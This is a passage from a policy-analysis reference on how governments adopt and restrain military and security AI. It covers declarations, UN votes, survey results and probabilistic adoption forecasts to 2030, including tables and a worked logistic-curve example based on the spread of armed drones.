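Autocrats also have reasons to limit their own officials. During the pandemic, China gave people green, yellow or red health codes that could decide whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Such abuse can make the public distrust the whole system. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such errors push autocrats to repeatedly tighten control and then suddenly loosen it. Their main example is December 2022, when Beijing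 dropped most of its pandemic restrictions after nationwide protests.

But the economy was also under strain, so the protests may not have been decisive. The authorities also kept detaining some of the protesters. Beijing seems to have been worried about unrest rather than people's rights, and an autocracy that restrains itself out of fear of unrest can reverse course as soon as the danger passes.

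Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they also argue that better AI will not solve the problem of false alarms because real dissidents are so rare. If the system in the earlier example were 99.99% accurate, it would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000, and about one in 11 of those flagged would be a threat. An AI agent could also read each person's messages and travel records before an officer looked at the case, so false alarms would take much less work to check. Dissidents would still adapt, and local officials would still manipulate the data, but frontier AI could weaken one of the practical limits on repression, which would make a government's values matter more.

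### Who signs declarations on military AI

The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding agreement launched in 2023, calls for military AI to comply with international law and stay within a responsible human chain of command. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Bahrain, in practice an absolute monarchy, was chosen to help chair the working groups. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists Singapore and Libya among the signatories, alongside Britain, Japan and Australia.

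The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. Thirty-five countries endorsed the 2026 text at the summit in Spain, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. V-Dem classifies at least six of the 45 as autocracies: Hungary, Morocco, Pakistan, Singapore, Turkey and Ukraine. The table uses the same 37 US allies as the earlier test of who got access to Anthropic's Mythos.

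| Group | Endorsed the 2026 text |
|---|---|
| US allies | 28 of 37 (76%) |
| Countries that are neither US allies nor the US itself | 17 of 141 (12%) |
| Democracies | At most 39 of 87 (45%) |
| Autocracies | At least 6 of 92 (7%) |

Democracies were much more likely than autocracies to endorse the text, but being a US ally predicts endorsement even better, even though the United States itself refused. Many of these allies are European countries that have worked together on the issue since the first summit in The Hague, so the pattern probably reflects diplomatic habits as well as values. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that uncertainty about relations between Europe and the United States had made some countries hesitate to sign. Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection, are not among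 the endorsers.

### How states vote and what they build

Votes at the United Nations separate democracies from autocracies even less clearly. In December 2025 the General Assembly backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained. Four of these 13 states are democracies, so about 5% of democracies and 10% of autocracies withheld their support.

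Voting yes required little of states, because the resolution only called on them to work towards completing the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The next table compares six states' positions with what they have built or used.

| State | 2026 summit text | UN vote, December 2025 | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Endorsed | Neither opposed nor abstained | Semi-autonomous border gun |
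| Ukraine | Endorsed | Neither opposed nor abstained | Drones that can stay on a target after losing contact with the pilot |
| Turkey | Endorsed | Abstained | Heavy investment in autonomous weapons |
| China | Refused | Abstained | Heavy investment in autonomous weapons |
| Israel | Refused | Against | Software that helps choose targets |
| United States | Refused | Against | Language models that help process targets |

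The entries for Turkey and China come from Human Rights Watch (2024), which also named India, Iran and Israel as heavy investors. The three states that endorsed the summit text are not obviously more restrained than the three that refused, but their endorsement may not be hypocritical, because the text does not ban any of these weapons.

A state that votes against a restriction may still exercise restraint. Britain, France and the United States voted against a 2025 resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. All three had promised in a joint 2022 paper to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution, such as its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

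Negotiations on a binding treaty would be a better test, but they have not begun. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough.

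The 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. They agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and have not decided whether it will be binding. A former official of the UN's nuclear agency said that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The consensus rule also lets a government call for a treaty while it keeps developing the weapons, confident that Russia or the United States will block the treaty.

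### What the public will accept

Elected governments might restrain military AI because voters dislike it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely):

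- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying possible targets for air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack during combat
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention

The last of these was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, so one designed to attack would probably have been less popular.

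Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how well people's other attitudes predicted their average support across all six uses. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of belief that AI benefits society was associated with 0.45 points more support. Each extra point of hawkishness, or willingness to use military force, was associated with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to letting machines kill without human control had almost no association with support (−0.01).

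That opposition did matter for the fully autonomous weapon, where one standard deviation more opposition was associated with 0.17 points less support, compared with 0.02 points for the six uses together. Belief in AI's benefits was a much stronger predictor, at 0.74. Voters are therefore unlikely to stop their armed forces from using AI to analyse images or plan operations, though they might resist a weapon that kills without human approval.

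People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. Some may fear that rival countries will get it first. Or some respondents may give high ratings to every question, which would create a false link between perceived risk and support and could hide some of the effect of moral opposition.

Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries rather than among people within them. Support was relatively high in both China and Taiwan, which have opposite political systems. This suggests that regime type has little to do with what people will accept, but the survey covers only one autocracy, and Chinese respondents may not have felt free to criticise their army. The survey also can't show whether governments listen to their voters on this subject.

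### When democracies drop their safeguards

A democratic safeguard may last only until the next election. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, under Joe Biden, and against a similar one in 2025, under Donald Trump, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). American policy on spyware also loosened after that election, and in 2026 the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's conditions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Regime type would not have predicted any of these reversals. But they don't show how much American soldiers' use of AI changed, because a UN vote doesn't alter a commander's orders.

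Governments can also set aside safeguards, even binding ones, when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all democracies, moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. They had accepted the ban when they felt safer. If they were willing to give up a ban on an old weapon that kills indiscriminately, they probably would not keep a non-binding promise about AI for long in a war. The EU's AI Act already includes an exception for preventing a terrorist attack.

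### Telling real restraint from stated restraint

An agency shows restraint when it could use a tool in a way that would help it, but doesn't. A country that opposes autonomous weapons but has none gives up nothing, so its opposition is much weaker evidence of restraint than a police force leaving its live facial recognition switched off at a protest.

The EU's AI Act should make some of this evidence available. National authorities must report each year on police use of live facial recognition, and the Commission must publish combined figures. Researchers could compare how this use has changed since 2025 in EU countries and in Britain, which the Act does not cover. They would also need to count searches of recorded footage, because police could stop scanning faces live but search video of the same people an hour later. The law would then have changed the timing of the surveillance more than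 its extent.

The number of refused applications would also be informative, but it is easy to misread. A judge who approves all 500 requests may be approving them without scrutiny, or the police may only ask when they have a strong case. Independent reviewers would have to read a sample of the requests to tell which. They could also check who was on the watchlists, where officers set the cutoff for a match, and whether the police punished anyone for breaking the rules.

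For armed forces, useful figures would include how long people spend reviewing each AI-suggested target and how many they reject. If 50 officers working ten-hour shifts had to review 5,000 suggested targets a day, they would have six minutes for each. Five officers would have 36 seconds. In both cases, a government could truthfully say that a human approves every strike. These records are usually classified, so outsiders may see them only after a leak, a court case or an inquiry into a strike that went wrong.

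## Which governments will adopt frontier AI for security by 2030?

By the end of 2030, most rich governments will probably have a security agency that uses frontier AI routinely, whether or not they are democracies or American allies. The chances are about even for poorer governments. Fewer governments will let AI agents act in live operations.

The probabilities in this section are this reference's own inferences, not published findings. They cover the 179 countries in V-Dem's classification, in five groups:

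- States that build frontier models: the United States and China.
- Close allies: the same 37 US allies as in the earlier tests. France is one of them, because its models are well behind the best.
- Rich states outside those alliances: about 25 high-income countries, such as Israel, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland.
- Poorer autocracies: about 80 countries, such as Egypt, India and Vietnam.
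- Poorer democracies: about 35 countries, such as Brazil, Ghana and South Africa.

Each figure is the chance that more than half of the states in a group will have reached that stage by the end of the year.

| Group | Access, 2027 | Access, 2030 | Routine use, 2027 | Routine use, 2030 | Agents in live operations, 2027 | Agents in live operations, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 99% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 92% |
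| Close allies | 98% | 98% | 65% | 93% | 12% | 65% |
| Rich non-allies | 96% | 97% | 50% | 88% | 10% | 55% |
| Poorer autocracies | 90% | 94% | 10% | 50% | 2% | 20% |
| Poorer democracies | 92% | 95% | 10% | 50% | 1% | 15% |

The 20% chance for poorer autocracies is the chance that more than 40 of the 80 will use agents, not the share of them that will.

The forecasts for routine use in 2030 are 38 points higher for rich non-allies than for poorer states, but equal for poorer autocracies and poorer democracies. They are therefore based on the assumption that resources matter much more than regime type. However, the groups are defined by income, which is only a rough guide to state capacity.

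### How to judge the forecasts

A state reaches a stage when at least one of its security agencies does. A model counts as frontier if it is no more than 12 months behind the best model on sale, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many capability tests.

- **Access:** a supplier is willing and legally able to serve the agency, or the agency can download a frontier model and has enough computers to run it for 100 staff.
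- **Routine use:** at least 1,000 staff, or 5% of the agency if that is fewer, use a frontier model every week for ordinary work.
- **Agents in live operations:** an AI agent takes actions in a real operation without a person approving each one. Cutting an intruder off from a military network would count, but recommending a target would not.

The access forecasts are high because of the 12-month limit. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so a government that no American company will serve can still download a model that qualifies. With a three-month limit, open-weight models would usually not qualify, and the 2030 access forecast for poorer autocracies would fall to perhaps 45%.

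Secrecy makes the other two stages harder to judge. Eighteen months after each date, three researchers who did not make the forecasts should decide whether each state had more likely than not reached each stage. They should leave out states with no useful evidence, because counting them as non-adopters would make secretive governments look slow to adopt. But adopters leave more traces than non-adopters, so leaving states out could make adoption look too common. The researchers could check for this bias by investigating in depth ten randomly chosen states from each large group. If they can judge fewer than half of the states in a group, they should declare that group's forecast void.

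### Why early counts fit many curves

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as users and sellers multiply, and slows again when few potential adopters remain. The commonest version is the logistic curve:

*y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *y* is the number of adopters at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when growth is fastest.

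Fitting this curve to early counts usually fails to predict later adoption. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why. While *y* is far below *L*, the curve grows almost exponentially whatever the ceiling is, so early data give a good estimate of *k* but provide almost no information about *L* or *t*₀.

For example, Drone Wars UK's *New research shows rise in number of states deploying armed drones* (2018) counted three states with armed drones in 2013 and 12 in May 2018. Every curve in the next table passes exactly through both counts.

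| Assumed ceiling | States with armed drones in November 2026, according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 30 | 28 |
| 60 | 47 |
| 100 | 63 |
| 195 | 84 |

The actual number of states with armed drones was 54, but nobody could have chosen the right curve from the 2018 data. The ceiling is still unclear. Growth seems to have slowed since Drone Wars UK counted 48 states in March 2025, which might suggest a ceiling of about 60, but its latest list names eight more countries that are close to acquiring armed drones, which would bring the total to 62.

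Fitting the adoption curve by computer doesn't make early estimates of its ceiling reliable. Sandberg and colleagues note that these estimates tend towards twice the current level, which in 2018 would have meant 24 states. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and some researchers trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

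Early adopters may also differ from later ones. If the first users of frontier AI are rich states with AI companies at home, their speed is weak evidence of how fast Ghana or Uzbekistan will follow. A new seller can change the rate of adoption too. A curve fitted to African countries' drone imports before 2020 would not have predicted the surge that CNAS (2024) recorded after Turkish exports rose sharply.

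Knowing more about the process helps in estimating a curve's ceiling. In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from the early part of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did, though single estimates varied much more. For governments, the ceiling can't be higher than the number of states in the group.

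### A worked example: routine use in poorer autocracies

The forecasts for poorer autocracies start from armed drones. China began delivering them widely around the start of 2015. By May 2018, after 3.4 years, about five of the 80 poorer autocracies had them. Drone Wars UK's November 2026 list includes about 30, after 11.9 years. A logistic curve through these two counts, with all 80 states as the ceiling, has a growth rate of 0.26 a year and reaches half the group after 13.9 years. (The ceiling is an assumption, and a doubtful one for drones, but nearly every security agency has paperwork that a language model could help with.)

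For frontier AI, the equivalent starting point is early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong open-weight model. At the pace of armed drones, about 6% of the group would have adopted frontier AI by the end of 2027, three years on, and 11% by the end of 2030, six years on. For half the group to have it by the end of 2030, frontier AI would need to spread 2.3 times as fast as armed drones did (13.9 ÷ 6).

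Frontier AI will probably spread faster than armed drones did, because small states can license a model instead of building one (Belfer Center, 2025). AI surveillance gives a rough idea of how much faster. About four in ten autocracies had it in 2019, roughly five years after facial recognition became good enough to sell widely. Armed drones took about 12 years to reach the same share of poorer autocracies, so AI surveillance spread about two and a half times as fast. Frontier AI doesn't require thousands of cameras, so the best guess here is that it will spread three times as fast as armed drones.

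That guess could easily be wrong. A cheap technology doesn't always spread quickly: Pickrell (2019) reports that the number of countries with any kind of military drone rose only from about 60 in 2010 to 95 in 2019. The calculation therefore assumes four chances in five that frontier AI spreads between 1.5 and six times as fast as armed drones. (In technical terms, the speed-up has a log-normal distribution with a median of 3.)

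The estimate also has to be adjusted for supplier control. Suppose 10% of the 80 states can neither rent nor run a frontier model. More than half of the 80 will then adopt only if 56% of the remaining 72 do, which would take longer.

The last adjustment is for governments that acquire frontier AI but don't use it. Some governments may have bought armed drones for prestige, and access to a chatbot is even easier to buy and leave unused. If a quarter of the states that acquire frontier AI never use it routinely, then 74% of the states that can get it would have to acquire it.

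| Assumptions | Time needed at the pace of armed drones | Speed-up needed by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper access only | 13.9 years | 2.3 times | 68% | 21% |
| And 10% can't get a model | 14.7 years | 2.5 times | 64% | 18% |
| And a quarter of owners don't use it | 17.9 years | 3.0 times | 50% | 10% |

The forecasts come from the bottom row and depend heavily on the guess about how fast frontier AI will spread. The 2030 forecast of 50% assumes that it will most likely spread three times as fast as armed drones. Changing that guess to twice as fast would lower the forecast to 23%, and changing it to four times as fast would raise it to 70%.

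### Why the other forecasts differ

At most five poorer democracies, or about one in seven, have armed drones, compared with three in eight poorer autocracies. The same method would give poorer democracies a much lower forecast. But many of the autocracies bought drones to fight insurgents, which is less of a reason to buy office software, and AI surveillance spread about equally among democracies and autocracies. Poorer democracies can also rent American models more easily. These factors might roughly offset their slower start.

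Access and routine use need separate forecasts because the gap between countries can narrow in one while it widens in the other. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. New technologies took an average of 42 years to reach a country, but poor countries have been getting them with less delay relative to rich ones. Over the same period, the gap in how intensively countries use the technologies has widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones.

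These technologies were used across whole economies, and a government can equip a single agency far better than the rest of the country. But civilian use of AI already shows a similar gap between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that over 50% of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. Neither of these two leading adopters is a democracy or a US treaty ally, which is one reason rich non-allies rank close behind the allies in the forecasts.

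Small allies are the main reason the allies' forecast for routine use in 2027 isn't higher. A majority of the 37 states is at least 19, so adoption by Germany and Japan wouldn't be enough without countries like Albania, Latvia and Portugal.

The agent forecasts depend more than the others on how fast AI improves. Few commanders would let a slightly unreliable model act on a live network, though it could still draft reports. If agents can do most of a skilled cyber analyst's work by the end of 2027, the 2030 agent forecasts for allies and rich non-allies should rise by about 15 points, while the access forecasts would hardly change.

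### What other forecasters expect

In 2014, several experts made a similar forecast about armed drones. *Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within 10 Years* (Tucker, 2014) quoted the robotics professor Noel Sharkey, who said that once China began exporting them, "they're going to be everywhere really quickly". About ten years later, roughly a quarter of countries had them. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot at Duke University, had thought that most countries could have armed drones by then, but doubted that they would, because of the cost and the sophisticated ground stations.

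Tucker opened by predicting that virtually every country would be *able* to build or acquire armed drones. This was close to right, because by 2024 Turkey was willing to sell them to almost anyone. The headline's forecast that countries would actually own them was poor.

Published AI forecasts mostly concern civil government or autonomous weapons, and none seems to cover police forces. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents for routine decisions by 2028. If that means national governments, about 143 of the 179 countries would be using them. Even if every country in the three richer groups did so, about 79 of the 115 poorer countries (69%) would have to as well.

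This is much bolder than the forecasts here, though one tax office automating one decision might be enough to count. Gartner gives no method, and in its own survey of 138 people in government organisations, 41% reported struggling with disconnected strategies and 31% with old computer systems.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus (2025) were asked when a G-20 country will first field lethal AI weapons that need no human involvement. Their median was May 2031, and they gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen before late April 2029. This need not conflict with the 92% forecast for agents in the United States and China by 2030, because that forecast counts agents that only defend a network, while the Metaculus question requires a lethal weapon. Only 17 people had made a forecast, and the figures date from 2025, so they are weak evidence either way.

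Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030* (2025) expected the biggest advances in logistics, intelligence and decision-making rather than in autonomous weapons. In the forecasts here, routine use similarly becomes common well before agents do.

### Three events that would change the ranking

Stricter American control, better open-weight models or a serious accident could each change which governments adopt first. The next table shows how each would affect the forecasts for agents in live operations by 2030. Those forecasts are more sensitive to these events than the forecasts for access or routine use.

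| Group | Forecast now | If US control tightens | If open-weight models reach the frontier | After a major incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 92% | 92% | 93% | 88% |
| Close allies | 65% | 60% | 70% | 45% |
| Rich non-allies | 55% | 40% | 72% | 50% |
| Poorer autocracies | 20% | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Poorer democracies | 15% | 8% | 20% | 8% |

Under **tighter US control**, Washington would require any foreign security agency to get a licence to use the best American models, and would keep the rule for at least a year. There is about a 30% chance of this by 2030. So far, restrictions have been short. The June 2026 order lasted less than three weeks, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Washington dropped its request to withhold new models from Britain's testers before release.

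Allies would probably get licences first. Because most allies are democracies, regime type would then seem to predict adoption better. Suppose regime type had no effect of its own, and 90% of allies and 40% of all other countries except the two builders adopted agents. If about 34 of the 37 allies are democracies, adoption would still be about 60% among democracies and 42% among autocracies.

State capacity would also matter more among governments that Washington refused, because only the capable ones could run a good alternative themselves. Poorer democracies outside the alliances might lose the most, since they are more likely to have built their work around American models. Over time, even allies might seek alternatives to American models. Chatham House (2026) expects governments to put more money into "sovereign AI" built by domestic companies, and thinks competing blocs of politically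 aligned states could emerge.

There is about a 20% chance that **open-weight models will reach the frontier** by 2030, meaning that the best one stays within a month of the best closed model for a year. The gap is already small, but it is wider in cyber operations, where it matters most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models, which would widen the gap.

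If the best models were free to download, no supplier could refuse a government or cut it off. State capacity would then predict adoption better than it does now, and regime type less well, because the remaining differences between governments would come mostly from computers, skilled staff and organisation. Rich countries that are not US allies would gain most and might overtake the allies, since some of them currently have good reason to fear building military operations around a rented American model. Politics would still affect how agencies used the models, particularly because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as Semafor notes.

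**A major incident** has about a 35% chance of happening by 2030. To count, the government or an independent inquiry must confirm that an agency's own AI killed at least ten civilians by mistake or shut down an essential service for more than a day. Forecasters surveyed for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* most often expected AI disasters to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

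Regime type would predict adoption better after an incident. In a democracy, courts, journalists and opposition parties could force agencies to suspend their AI agents, while an autocracy could more easily hide the cause or blame an enemy. Rich non-allies, several of which are autocracies, might therefore move ahead of the allies.

The drone record suggests that accidents could slow adoption less than people expect. An Iraqi drone killed nine friendly militia fighters in January 2017, and Iraq later bought a newer Chinese model. After a Nigerian drone strike hit a religious festival in December 2023, the president ordered an investigation. A year later, a senior officer said that the armed forces were about to receive many more drones. In April 2026, another strike reportedly killed at least 100 civilians. Both governments were fighting insurgents at the time. An accident in a peaceful country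 would probably lead to a longer pause.

### What to watch

| Public indicator | What it would help to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed or enlarged contracts | Routine use | Intelligence services rarely publish theirs |
| Tenders for agents that can act in other systems | Preparation for live operations | The winning company may not deliver |
| Export licences granted and refused | Supplier control | Governments that expect a refusal may not apply |
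| Reports by auditors and inspectors | Depth of use, and failures | Mostly available in democracies |
| Defence and police orders for AI chips | Ability to run open-weight models | The chips may be for something else |
| Epoch AI's gap between open and closed models | Whether refusing to sell still matters | Test scores may not reflect an agency's work |

Renewals are better evidence of use than first contracts, because an agency is less likely to pay again for something its staff ignore. In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies. That is evidence of a purchase, but a second, larger contract in 2028 would be much better evidence that staff use the product.

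Two public trackers could help settle the forecasts, though neither could do so alone. By June 2026, the *Global Military AI Tracker* had found military AI activity in all 73 countries it covers, which exclude the United States and China. This is partly because it includes any country with documented activity. It also counts a model as a military partnership if the developer is "credibly positioned" to supply it, a much weaker standard than routine use. MacKenzie's *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* describes a map, updated quarterly, of defence AI policies in 45 countries. The map should show when governments change their rules on buying and using AI, but not whether their agencies follow them.

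Attendance at international summits is a poor indicator of adoption. Horowitz and Kahn note that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to the 2026 summit on military AI than to the 2024 summit, even as armed forces around the world adopted AI faster.

These indicators should show by the end of 2027 whether the 2030 forecasts need to change. If fewer than ten allies show good evidence of routine use by then, the forecast for allies should fall from 93% to about 80%. If more than 20 poorer autocracies show such evidence, frontier AI will be spreading among them at least three times as fast as armed drones did, and the forecast for them should rise from 50% to about 70%.
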